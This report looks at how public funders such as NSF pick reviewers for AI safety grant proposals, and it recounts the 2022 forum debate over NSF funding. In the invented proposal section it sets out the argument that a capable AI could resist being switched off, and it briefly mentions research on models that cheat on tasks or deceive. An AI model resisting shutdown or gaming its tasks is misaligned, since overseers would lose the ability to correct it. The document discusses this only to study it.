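# Who reviews AI safety grant proposals at public funders, and how reviewers' expertise affects what is funded

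## How grant reviewers are chosen, and what different fields mean by rigor

Several public funders now pay for AI safety research, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Union, through its Horizon Europe programme. Much of the field is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended, including systems more capable than today's. Most public funders of science choose projects by peer review, in which outside researchers judge the proposals before officials decide which to fund.

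Some alignment researchers think this arrangement works against them. They say funders draw reviewers mostly from mainstream machine learning, fairness research (which measures and tries to reduce unequal treatment of groups by automated systems) and formal methods (mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification). Reviewers from these fields have settled ideas about rigor, feasibility and track record (the past outputs by which they judge whether a team can deliver). The critics say those ideas count against early-stage work and applicants outside universities. Whether they are right depends partly on who the reviewers are, which funders mostly keep confidential, and partly on whether a reviewer's field changes the verdict at all.

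### From the call to the signature

A grant competition opens with a call for proposals, in which the funder says what it wants to fund, who may apply and how it will judge applications. Some funders first ask for an expression of interest, a short application that they use to decide who may submit a full one.

Full proposals go to a program officer, the funder's employee who picks the reviewers and recommends awards based on their advice. At NSF, the program officer usually sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts. However, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) set the minimum at two reviews, one of which NSF staff may write. Some experts write their reviews alone, while others sit on a panel, where they score and discuss a set of proposals together.

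In *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US funder of medical research, describes how it turns reviewers' scores into awards. At least three members of a review group write critiques of an application, and each gives it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The group generally discusses only the applications whose average preliminary score falls in the better half. After the discussion, every member enters a final score, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages these scores. Program staff then weigh the result against their institute's priorities and draw up a funding plan for its leaders to approve.

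About three reviewers control whether the rest of the group discusses a proposal. Their influence has grown recently. With more than 35,000 applications waiting for a single round of decisions, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) kept the share that most groups discuss at 30 to 35 percent. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without being discussed. NIH has also proposed to stop releasing the final score, even to its own program staff, and to report only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". One reason it gave is that scores do not distinguish very well between good applications and slightly better ones. The change would leave more to the program officer's judgement.

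Reviewers only advise. At NSF, a division director normally approves the program officer's recommendation, and then a grants and agreements officer, who alone may commit the money, signs the award. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed giving political appointees approval power over federal grants. NSF planned to change its own process to match, then dropped the plan for now, as van Deelen reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). Outside reviewers have less influence at agencies such as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where a programme director designs a programme and largely chooses what it funds.

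### Who is in the pool, and why outsiders cannot see it

The reviewer pool is the set of people a funder calls on to judge proposals. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), NSF renewed its Proposal Review Panel for Computer and Network Systems, which is actually a pool from which staff assemble many panels. It has about 740 members across all its meetings and expects to recommend roughly $168 million in grants in a year. NSF budgeted about $426,000 to pay the members, or about $576 each, so reviewing is close to volunteer work. It described the members as coming from disciplines such as computing, engineering and mathematics, which would be true whether or not a panel included any alignment specialists.

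Program officers find reviewers in several ways. NSF applicants can suggest reviewers and list people they would rather avoid, though the officer may ignore both lists. Staff can also use NSF's *Find Reviewers* software. According to its instructions, they search proposals, look up the investigators behind them and collect potential reviewers in a "shopping cart". Under an NSF privacy notice, staff may also copy details from existing records into the file they use to find candidate reviewers.

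These methods favour people who have already dealt with NSF. If an AI safety researcher at a nonprofit or company outside the university system has never applied for an NSF grant, a search of proposals will not find them, judging from how the tool works. A program officer who reads the alignment literature can still contact such a researcher directly.

This inference is hard to check against actual panels because NSF does not release reviewers' names. Applicants get the full text of their reviews with the reviewers' identities removed. The January 2026 version of the form that NSF panelists sign forbids them to disclose which panel they served on or who else was on it. NSF's *Proposal Review Panels* lists upcoming meetings, which are closed to the public because they cover salaries, unpublished technical ideas and other private information. The main argument for keeping names secret is that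 it lets reviewers be candid. A young researcher may have to criticize a proposal by someone who will later referee their papers or sit on their hiring committee. A lawyer for NSF (1996) made this argument when a federal appeals court upheld the practice in the 1990s, saying that the agency depends on the frank opinions of thousands of volunteers.

When funders keep reviewers' names confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a panel included anyone who knew the subject. As a compromise, NIH publishes the rosters of its review groups and warns applicants not to contact the members, and the European Commission publishes names of experts it has used. A roster shows who belonged to a group, but usually not who wrote which critique.

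Where no roster exists, any statement about the reviewers is an inference from indirect evidence, and the kinds of evidence differ a good deal in strength:

- A program officer's home division suggests whom the officer knows and is likely to call. It is weak evidence about any particular panel.
- Award lists are public, and anyone can request the text of a winning NSF proposal under the Freedom of Information Act. But NSF keeps declined proposals confidential. A list with no conceptual alignment work on it could mean that reviewers rejected such work or that nobody submitted any.
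- Attendance lists from a funder's workshops show which researchers its staff have met. Some will have become reviewers, and the list cannot show which.
- Published expert lists contain real names, typically sorted by programme or year. They establish who was in the pool, and less often who judged a given proposal.

NSF allows former panelists to mention their NSF role in a longer biography, so a CV may confirm that someone reviewed proposals without showing for which programme. Outsiders can see reviewers' reasoning directly only when an applicant makes the reviews public. These applicants are not a random sample, since people with a grievance have more reason to publish.

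### Four readers of one proposal

In an invented proposal, three researchers at a small nonprofit ask for £350,000 over eighteen months. They want to know under what conditions an AI system that accepts correction from people will keep accepting it once it is capable enough to resist. They will spend the first six months working on a definition of "accepting correction" that does not depend on how capable the system is. In the remaining year, they will train small language models on tasks where a model loses reward by obeying an instruction to stop, and check whether the definition predicts which models still obey as the loss grows. They have published two papers and a series of online essays but have no preliminary results.

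A reviewer from mainstream machine learning will focus on the experiments. A good paper in that field usually reports a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, and compares it with baselines, which are existing methods run under the same conditions. A gain of two points means little if two runs of the same method differ by three. This reviewer would like the second phase of the proposal because it involves trained models and a prediction that could turn out false. But they would ask what the baseline is, since the size of the penalty for stopping might predict obedience just as well without a new definition. They would also object that the models are small, that no pilot run shows the effect exists, and that spending six months defining a term looks like a slow start.

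The formal methods reader might well prefer those six months to everything after them. Work in this field starts from a specification, a statement of required behaviour exact enough that a proof can settle whether a system satisfies it. In a standard example, *f*(*x*) is the label that an image classifier *f* gives to image *x*. The specification might be that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ within a distance *ε* of *x*, so that no small change to the image can change its label. Testing a million altered images supports that statement, but a proof covers every image within the distance. Neither establishes that the original label was correct. This reader would praise the team for wanting to define its terms before it runs anything, but would fault the proposal for offering no candidate definition, no theorem it hopes to prove and no class of systems for which a proof looks possible.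 The experiments sample behaviour, and a sample gives no guarantee about a system with new abilities.

Fairness researchers usually start with a harm and the people who bear it. Suppose a hiring filter wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants from one group and 25 percent from another. The 15-point gap is a finding, and a careful study will also explain where the data came from and whether the affected people had any say. A reviewer with this background could see value in research on whether people keep the power to correct a machine, but could also ask whether the system accepts corrections from the developer, the paying customer, or a person it has just turned down for a job. The proposal does not specify this, and it identifies no group that the problem harms today.

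Two recent papers close to this tradition make the objection in general terms. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is fundamentally a question of governance, and that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, doubt that full alignment is reachable, because nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model. Neither paper is a grant review, and a sceptic about the concept of alignment could still score a particular project generously. The two sides also agree on more than the dispute suggests. Ahmed and colleagues include unauthorised actions by AI agents in their list of harms, which is close to what the invented team wants to prevent.

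The fourth reader works on conceptual alignment research, which consists largely of arguments about systems that may not yet exist. One well-known argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal will fail to reach it if someone switches the system off. A capable enough planner can work this out, so it could come to resist being switched off even though nobody trained it to. People in this area judge such an argument by looking for hidden premises, such as that the system plans or has a stable goal, by constructing counterexamples, and by asking whether the conclusion would still hold as capabilities grow. The fourth reader would praise the choice of question, since the danger lies in the move from being unable to resist to being able to, but would see the year of experiments as the weak part. A small model may obey a stop instruction only because it can't do otherwise, in which case its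 obedience is poor evidence about a system that can. This reader would want a page on why the result should carry over to such a system.

These reactions might correspond to the following invented scores on NIH's scale, where lower is better: machine learning 5, formal methods 6, fairness 7, and conceptual alignment 2. If the panel discusses only proposals that average 4.5 or better, it would not discuss this one with the first three reviewers, whose scores average 6. Replacing the fairness reviewer with the conceptual alignment reviewer would bring the average to about 4.3, and the panel would discuss it. The program officer's choice of reviewers would therefore determine whether the same proposal is discussed.

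The readers are simplified. Many researchers belong to two of these communities, and a funder can tell reviewers in the call for proposals to set aside the usual demands for pilot data. The fourth reader's 2 is not the correct score against which to judge the others, since a specialist may overvalue their own field's questions.

### Is alignment still preparadigmatic?

Alignment researchers often explain such disagreements by calling their field preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on its problems, its methods or what counts as success. The idea goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argues that researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a body of admired past solutions from which they learn which puzzles to take up and which tools to use. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools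 each build from their own foundations, as researchers studying light did before Newton.

Peer review is much easier in a field with a shared paradigm. A reviewer in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers, can immediately tell whether a paper offers a faster algorithm or a proof that no fast algorithm exists, and knows roughly how valuable each is, whoever the author is. Without such shared categories, a reviewer has to rely on something else, such as the applicant's reputation or the standards of the reviewer's own field.

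*Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what goals and agency are), applies the label in its title to that field and to alignment more generally. Dovetail says researchers broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems, but not on the concepts, theories and methods for making progress on them. A reviewer can therefore fairly ask an applicant which of the known problems the work addresses.

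By 2026 the label fits some parts of the field much better than others. Much alignment research is now experimental. Researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether an audit finds it, look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, or count how often a monitoring system catches a model that cheats on its task. These studies have measurable outcomes and something to compare them with, so a competent machine learning reviewer can judge most of their content. Researchers don't yet agree on what a result on today's models implies for more capable ones, and two of them can accept every number in an experiment but disagree about whether it was worth running. Proposals whose value depends on that inference are therefore most at risk from an unsuitable reviewer, while a proposal for a better monitoring method probably faces little more risk than an ordinary machine learning proposal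 does.

Some people in AI safety would stop calling the field "preparadigmatic". Kuhn's theory draws mostly on historical cases that he selected, and a large engineering effort such as the Apollo programme may be a better model for making a technology safe than the birth of a science. An applicant with no method can also use the term to blame the state of the field for a weak proposal. Kuhn's account gives little support for this excuse, because in it a paradigm wins followers by solving a few problems that practitioners already consider acute. A reviewer who asks to see some concrete success is therefore asking for what would end the preparadigmatic stage.

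### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Suppose a program officer accepts all this and sets out to find specialists. The next obstacle is the conflict-of-interest rules, which stop people from judging their friends, rivals and employers. NSF's form tells panelists to stop work and call the program officer if a proposal involves any of the following:

- someone with whom they wrote a paper or worked on a project in the past 48 months;
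- their PhD adviser or a PhD student of theirs, however long ago;
- their current employer, or one they left within the past 12 months;
- an organisation that gave them an award or honorarium in the past 12 months.

Other funders set different rules on conflicts of interest. UKRI is the umbrella body for the British research councils. Its *Conflicts of interest for peer reviewer*, which covers the Arts and Humanities Research Council, treats joint authorship as a conflict for five years and bars people who apply to a funding round from reviewing for it. Knowing an applicant does not in itself disqualify a reviewer, because UKRI accepts that people in the same field know one another and asks them to declare their interests.

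These conflict-of-interest rules have little effect in a large field but can severely shrink the pool of reviewers in a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people in the world can judge a technical alignment proposal in depth. A funder receives 120 proposals, which name 160 of those people as investigators, and it bars applicants from reviewing in the same round. That leaves 240. For a given proposal, 30 of the 240 work at an institution involved in it or left one within the past year, and another 35 are recent coauthors or collaborators of its investigators, which leaves 175. If one in four agrees to review, the program officer has about 44 people to choose from.

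If one in four of the 240 potential reviewers agrees, the funder has 60 reviewers for the whole round. Three reviews for each of the 120 proposals means 360 reviews, or six per person. That load is manageable if the funder can find all 60. If only one in eight agrees, each person would do twelve. With 60 reviewers but 300 proposals, each would do fifteen, even before the funder excludes the additional applicants from the pool. In a field with 20,000 qualified people, the same 160 applicants and 65 colleagues and co-authors would make up about 1 percent of them.

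When program officers run out of specialists, they turn to reviewers from neighbouring fields. This creates expertise mismatch, a gap between what a reviewer knows and what they need to know to judge a proposal. Conflict-of-interest rules also don't exclude specialists at random. Active researchers with many collaborators have the most conflicts and are the most likely to be applying themselves, so the remaining specialists will tend to be newcomers, people who work alone and members of rival schools. Because so many people in the field have worked together, relaxing the rules could let a panel of insiders fund its friends. NSF allows waivers in some cases, with approval from its ethics staff. A funder can also find more specialists without asking anyone to judge a colleague, by recruiting abroad or paying enough that more of them agree to review.

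## The 2022 dispute over whether the US National Science Foundation should fund AI safety

AI safety researchers were arguing about NSF's reviewers before NSF had a programme for their field. In January 2022, Evan R. Murphy asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to help persuade NSF to fund AI safety research (*Action*, 2022). The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The movement's donors funded most of the field's work at the time.

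### A coordinated answer to NSF

Murphy's appeal concerned the Convergence Accelerator, an NSF programme that picks a few topics for funding each year. NSF had invited the public to suggest topics for 2023, with a deadline of 28 February. Murphy wanted a group of people to all submit responses arguing for AI safety.

The plan came from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist. In an email that Murphy quoted, she said that a large group of grantees had earlier sent NSF distinct but related proposals, and that NSF had then made disinformation one of its two topics for 2021. That call was worth $9 million and paid for some of her own research. She credited the coordinated responses with the choice, though NSF could have had other reasons for it.

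She expected the call's side effects to matter more than the money. Researchers who learned about AI safety from the call might move into the field. Even if NSF staff chose other topics for 2023, reading the responses might lead them to take the subject seriously, which could matter long after that competition ended. Some people also thought an NSF grant would make the research more credible to policymakers. NSF began funding AI safety the following year through a different programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

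### Larks's objection

Within eight hours, a commenter who posts as Larks asked how good the resulting grants would be. Larks first argued that NSF would be adding a slow source of money to a field that already had plenty. According to Larks, at least four major private funders offered short applications, quick decisions and well-connected expert reviewers, and all of them struggled to find enough good applicants.

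Larks argued that the NSF would choose reviewers who might have prestigious qualifications but no deep understanding of the problem. Its applications took a long time to write and decisions took more than six months, so many of the best researchers would apply to private funders instead. Larks worried that the remaining applicants would mostly be academics in related fields who could relabel their existing research as safety work, and that they would dilute the field without contributing much, as Larks thought had happened with AI ethics.

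Either weak reviewers or weak applicants could produce disappointing awards. Suppose NSF receives 100 proposals and funds 20. If only five come from strong alignment researchers, a panel that judges perfectly will fund all five. If 30 come from strong researchers but the reviewers can't tell those proposals from the rest, about six will be funded. The two lists of winners would look almost the same, but better reviewers would help only in the second case. An outsider would need the declined proposals to tell the cases apart, and NSF keeps those confidential.

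The premise that AI safety had plenty of money did not last. Murphy replied that the glut could end quickly if more researchers entered the field. Larks asked for numbers and noted that NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year, and this programme only $12.5 million. Even if NSF somehow put 2 percent of its budget, or $170 million, into AI safety, Larks was fairly confident that private donors could have paid for that much good work.

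FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the field's largest donors, went bankrupt in November 2022. In July 2023, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth 2023) reported that private funders had more promising applicants than they could fund. Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a private grant, based this mostly on conversations with grantmakers. One reader added that Lightspeed Grants, a private fund with $5 million to give away, had received 600 applications asking for about $150 million. Another estimated that only $2 million to $3 million of those requests were of high quality, but gave a range of $25,000 to $25 million. Others thought the real shortage was of people to evaluate grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government money overtook philanthropy in the field around 2023.

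Larks's contrast between expert private grantmakers and inexpert NSF reviewers also needs qualification. In a later discussion, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a manager at a private funder wrote that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. Four such hires had each directed large sums in grants within 18 months. A commenter under Wentworth's post, who had talked with funders, thought that most of the funders' decisions rested on superficial markers. This doesn't show that private grantmakers judge badly, since a recent graduate may know the alignment literature better than a professor of computer vision does. But their advantage seems to lie in knowing the field's people and ideas, and a public funder could also hire people with that knowledge.

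### What Habryka had heard from grantees

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, went further than Larks and thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. When Murphy asked why, Habryka gave what he called a very rough outline of his reasons. Over the years he had talked to several people at effective altruist and alignment organisations who had taken money from NSF or other government bodies. He thought all of them regretted it and had found that the money distorted the quality and direction of their research.

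Habryka's evidence is second-hand testimony from people he did not name or count. Their unanimity is some evidence, because if half of all such grantees were content, six chosen at random would all be unhappy only one time in 64. But Habryka's contacts were not a random sample, and people are more likely to bring up a grant that went badly. He also did not compare them with people who took private money, which can cause problems too. After FTX collapsed, some organisations were afraid to spend its grants in case they had to pay them back.

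His report also has little to do with reviewers, because reporting rules or pressure to publish could distort a project even if an excellent panel had chosen it. Private funders might well want to know how common such regrets are, but a few remembered conversations are too little evidence to estimate this.

Habryka also said that funders like NSF had derailed whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He did not explain the example, but critics usually say that early advocates used the word for machines that would build things atom by atom, and that government money then went mostly to materials science under the same name. That would be Larks's relabelling on a large scale. Habryka's remaining worries were that NSF money would attract hostile people to the field, and that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI could speed up a race to build it.

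Habryka saw no substantial chance that private money would stop being abundant within a few years. Eighteen months later, he signed rejection emails to Lightspeed Grants applicants.

### Wentworth and the flood of money

In a comment on Wentworth's 2023 post, a reader asked why so few people were lobbying politicians for research money. A reply, almost certainly by Wentworth himself, said that no funding would be better than public funding. People responding to that reply call its author John and mention Wentworth's own research. A later post, *The median researcher problem*, sets out the same idea at length, and commenters there also call the author John.

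Wentworth's argument starts from the idea that typical researchers, rather than the best ones, decide which work spreads through a field. The best psychologists could recognise a study with bad statistics, but for years the typical psychologist could not, so bad studies became famous. Wentworth applied this idea to a scenario in which a government suddenly spent $100 billion on alignment. He predicted that newcomers whose projects were about alignment in name only would soon make up more than 90 percent of the field. They would decide what counted as good work and, before long, judge the grants. Anyone doing useful research would then have to trick the system into paying for it.

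Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose 200 of the 300 people in a field do useful work. If a program officer draws three reviewers at random, useful researchers will hold a majority on about 74 percent of panels. New money then attracts 2,700 more people, of whom one in twenty does useful work. The field now has 335 useful researchers, but they make up only 11 percent of it and hold a majority on about 3 percent of panels.

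The result depends on reviewers being drawn at random. A program officer who knew the field could instead fill every panel from those 335 people, a larger group than before the money arrived. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether officials can recognise good alignment researchers. Wentworth doubted that they can. He argued that politicians at the top of a public funder understand almost nothing about the subject, so they either hand out money for political reasons or defer to those the field treats as experts, who by then would reflect the views of the typical researcher.

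He thought alignment was especially exposed because it has no equivalent of a clinical trial to show whether a method will control a system far more capable than today's. Cancer research also receives a great deal of money and, in his view, wastes much of it, but trials eventually show whether a drug works in patients. When a commenter asked him to name one kind of research that public funding would have prevented, he called it the wrong question and told a story about a farmer who ties a ribbon around the tree that marks a leprechaun's gold, goes home for a shovel, and comes back to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest. His point was that good work might still exist in a field full of bad work, but nobody could find it.

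Wentworth's considered position was milder than his opening line. Leaving aside the effect on research to make AI more capable, he was unsure whether a large injection of public money would do more good than harm. He was confident only that the benefit would be at least ten times smaller than a simple calculation suggested. He expected clear harm because the money would also speed up that capabilities research, so his strongest conclusion does not rest on his argument about reviewers.

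The replies found several weak points:

- A flood of private money would have the same effect, so the argument is really about the size and speed of funding, whoever supplies it.
- Machine learning is huge, depends heavily on public money and still makes progress. The commenter who raised this example thought that feedback from experiments might be part of the reason. Wentworth answered that the most dangerous problems in alignment are the ones where good feedback is missing.
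- France pays for many permanent research posts and, by one commenter's count, has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the top prize in mathematics, against 15 for the United States. Another commenter objected that anyone with the training can check a proof, while an alignment paper can contain correct mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.
- If nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, private funders can't either.

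The point about private funders is the hardest for Wentworth to answer. His argument works only if private funders can recognise good work that public funders would miss. That is possible, since the early private donors had at least noticed the problem before it was popular. But once a subject is popular, noticing it is much weaker evidence of a funder's good judgement.

The claim about typical researchers is also weak. *The median researcher problem* offers little evidence for it beyond its author's observations of how people share research. Commenters replied that a few prominent scientists have most of the influence in many fields, and that laboratory heads matter more than the average member. One recalled a researcher who knew that the work in their field was unreliable but carried on because the incentives favoured it. If incentives sustain bad work, reviewers who fully understand the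 problem might still fund it.

### The case for academic reviewers

Murphy accepted that NSF would waste some money and that the field might become diluted, but he thought a reasonable chance of more good research justified this. He also pointed to a 2019 US government plan for AI research, which showed that at least some officials were already familiar with the basic ideas. The plan covered AI systems that pursue badly specified goals and the long-term problem of aligning AI with human values.

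To limit the damage, Murphy then suggested that supporters ask NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. He thought that such concrete, experimental work was less likely to go astray, and that most alignment researchers agreed it was useful. That agreement has since weakened. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in the topic misguided, and that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work on it. A narrow call for proposals makes reviewing easier, but it ties public money to whatever the community favours when the funder writes the call.

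In other forum discussions, defenders of academic review answered Larks more generally. They argued that universities already support plenty of specialised, long-term research that no politician understands, because politicians don't choose the projects. One commenter observed that no one has a doctorate in protecting the distant future, and that no one needs one. On this view, a funder should send a proposal about machine learning to people who work on that part of machine learning, a proposal in ethics to ethicists, and a mixed proposal to some of each. Like journal editors, the funder's staff have to know whom to ask, but they don't have to be able to judge every project themselves.

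This works well for proposals in an existing field but less well for the conceptual work most at risk, such as an argument about how a system more capable than any today would treat an instruction to stop. A funder could split that proposal between a machine learning reviewer and a philosopher and still have no reviewer who knew the alignment literature. The comparison with editors suggests that funders should look beyond their usual reviewers when a proposal needs it, as good editors do for papers.

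Critics of academia answered that by the time a research idea has enough evidence to impress mainstream reviewers, the best opportunity has passed, and they compared this to buying Bitcoin late. A defender replied that reviewers can back an unproven idea if it comes with a workable method, and that the European Research Council runs grant schemes for high-risk projects with high potential gains. The defender added that if academic review is biased against good alignment proposals, critics should produce the ones it rejected.

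The challenge to produce rejected proposals is fair even though NSF keeps its files secret, because applicants can publish their own proposals and reviews. Failure to produce any would not refute Larks, since there would be none to show if strong researchers never apply. It would be stronger evidence against the claim that reviewers can't recognise good work when they read it.

### An insular field

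The 2022 critics assumed that people inside the AI safety community were the best judges of its research. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give reasons to question that. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, that grew out of effective altruism and concern about threats to human survival. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another. For example, someone might join a student group, read the forums, take a job that the community recommends, and then write papers for the same forums.

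Someone who accepts this view would see Larks's "well connected domain experts" as friends of the applicants. Larks wanted the community's ideas to reach NSF's grantmakers without distortion. But outside reviewers are useful partly because they haven't absorbed those ideas and may ask questions that insiders no longer ask. They can also spot a method that another field invented first. Transformer reports that some researchers in natural language processing are frustrated that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often reinvent existing techniques because they pay too little attention to mainstream academic venues.

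Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues set out to describe a culture, and they chose not to examine rival communities such as AI ethics in depth. They don't test whether insiders pick worse projects than outsiders do. A funder that distrusts the safety community's judgement will not get neutral reviews from mainstream computer scientists either, because their field has its own blind spots. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of a journal issue on AI and power, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in computer science publications. The field's peer review is also under strain, with overworked academics giving papers to ChatGPT to review.

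### Predictions for later programmes

Both sides of the dispute made claims that can be partly tested against later public programmes. Larks's view is harder to test because private funding stopped being so abundant, which gave strong researchers who would have ignored NSF in 2022 more reason to apply a year later. Several of the tests also require someone to judge which proposals are strong, and alignment specialists may disagree about that.

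| Who expected it | What later programmes would show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larks | Reviewers with good credentials misread what alignment proposals are about | Reviews that engage with a proposal's actual argument |
| Larks | Leading alignment researchers mostly don't apply | They apply in large numbers, even while private money is plentiful |
| Larks | Most winners come from related fields and change the label more than the work | Winners who had already published on alignment, or whose projects depart clearly from their earlier papers |
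| Habryka | Grantees regret taking the money, and their research drifts from what they wanted to do | Grantees apply again, and regret it no more often than people with private grants |
| Wentworth | As budgets grow, newcomers take over the panels and reward work that does little for alignment | Specialists keep their places on panels as the field expands |
| Defenders of academic review | Funders that look for suitable reviewers find them, and critics can produce few good proposals that were turned down | Applicants publish strong proposals together with reviews that missed the point |

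## The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

A year after Murphy's appeal, NSF started taking proposals on AI safety. Its call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), appeared in February 2023 and offered $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. A learning-enabled system has at least one part that learns from data, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. Michael Littman, who directed one of the three NSF divisions behind the programme, told Federal News Network that the problem was how to build software that is safe when deployed and stays safe as it adapts to new data.

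NSF published the programme's rules in full but kept the reviewers' names secret. The rules probably had more effect than the reviewers on whether conceptual alignment research was funded.

### Money and eligibility

NSF had two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was one of the largest private funders of alignment research. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the announced total, and filed it under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

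Applicants could propose either a Foundation project, costing up to $800,000 and lasting up to three years, or a Synergy project, costing from $800,001 to $1.5 million and lasting up to four years. In each round, NSF planned to fund up to five Foundation projects and up to four Synergy projects, for a maximum total of $10 million.

US universities and colleges could apply, and so could US nonprofits "directly associated with educational or research activities". NSF's examples of such nonprofits were museums, observatories, research laboratories and professional societies. A US alignment nonprofit would probably have counted as a research laboratory. Companies, groups outside the US and researchers without an institution could not submit proposals. Each person could take part in only one proposal per deadline, and the donors' employees could not take part in any, even as unpaid collaborators.

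### How NSF reviewed the proposals

NSF staff first checked that a proposal met the formal requirements. A program officer then read it and usually sent it to three to ten outside reviewers who were, in NSF's words, "experts in the particular fields represented by the proposal". NSF asked them to apply its two standard criteria, the project's potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society. Under both, reviewers had to consider whether the team was well qualified and had adequate resources, so an applicant with a thin track record could lose points however good the idea was. Reviewers also had to apply four criteria specific to this programme, which matched four required sections of the proposal.

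The program officer's recommendation then went through NSF's usual chain of approval, and NSF alone made the decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe the process and see proposals, panel summaries and reviews with the names removed. NSF also promised them the funded projects' annual and final reports.

Open Philanthropy employed the sort of specialist grantmakers whom Larks trusted more than NSF's reviewers, but its observer role gave them no vote. They probably had more influence before the programme was announced, since the announcement followed about a year of negotiation and NSF described the programme's objective as building on goals it shared with the donors. Some Open Philanthropy staff may also know from observing whether strong alignment proposals were rejected, which few other people outside NSF could know.

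### Who the reviewers probably were

NSF has named the four program officers. Jie Yang worked in the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which funds research on AI, robotics and how people interact with computers. Anindya Banerjee and Pavithra Prabhakar worked in Computing and Communication Foundations, which covers algorithms, programming languages and formal methods. David Corman worked in Computer and Network Systems, whose areas include cyber-physical systems, such as cars and power grids, in which software controls physical equipment. Prabhakar also co-authored a 2024 survey of formal verification for autonomous systems that navigate by camera. Program officers with these backgrounds would know many people in control engineering and formal methods, and possibly few in alignment.

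In February 2025, NSF brought the programme's grantees together with other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The organisers considered this too narrow, so they also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing. The report names 82 people, including the organiser and the discussion group leaders. Of these, 73 came from universities, six from NSF and two from companies (IBM Research and Galois, a firm known for formal methods). One divided her time between NASA and a university.

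No one on the list gave a nonacademic safety organisation as their affiliation. The participants did know such organisations' work, since their report cites two papers on data poisoning from FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and a benchmark for attacks on language models that the Center for AI Safety helped to build. The workshop was by invitation, and the list does not show whether anyone from these groups declined.

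The critics expected reviewers from mainstream machine learning, fairness research and formal methods. They did not mention control theory, which may have supplied many of the reviewers here. Control theorists study how to keep a machine within limits while it moves. They often define safety by a set of acceptable states and try to prove that a system starting inside the set never leaves it. Suppose a drone must stay below a ceiling at height *H*. If it is at height *h*, is rising at speed *v* and can slow down at a rate of at most *a*, it will avoid the ceiling only if

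*h* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *H*.

A drone rising at 2 metres per second towards a 3-metre ceiling, with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, needs 0.4 metres to stop. If it is still rising at that speed at 2.8 metres, it has not yet hit the ceiling but can no longer avoid it.

A reviewer with this training might take more interest in alignment than the critics would expect. An AI system that still obeys people but is gaining the ability to resist them looks a little like the drone at 2.8 metres. But the reviewer would want to know what the system's state is, which states are safe, and what equation describes how one state leads to the next. These take a line or two to write down for the drone, but nobody knows how to write them down for a large language model.

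Fairness researchers seem to have been less prominent. The report does not list fairness among the grantees' main backgrounds, although Olga Russakovsky, who has studied bias in image datasets, gave one of the workshop's three invited talks, and a few other participants have worked on fairness.

All of this is weak evidence about who reviewed the proposals. The workshop took place more than a year after the final deadline, and 13 of the 82 people named worked at Pennsylvania, so the list partly reflects who the hosts were and who could easily get to Philadelphia. Some participants had won grants and could not have reviewed in the round they won. Program officers also choose reviewers to match the proposals. If control theorists submitted most of the proposals, most of the reviewers and winners would be control theorists even if the reviewers didn't favour their own field.

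Most reviewers were very likely computer scientists and engineers at American universities. Specialists in control and formal methods were plausibly the largest group, though this is less certain. It is unknown whether anyone who followed the alignment literature sat on a panel. NSF staff could have found such people easily, since Daniel Brown, a roboticist at the University of Utah who later won a grant, had published a paper on verifying value alignment in 2021.

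### How a conceptual alignment proposal would have fared

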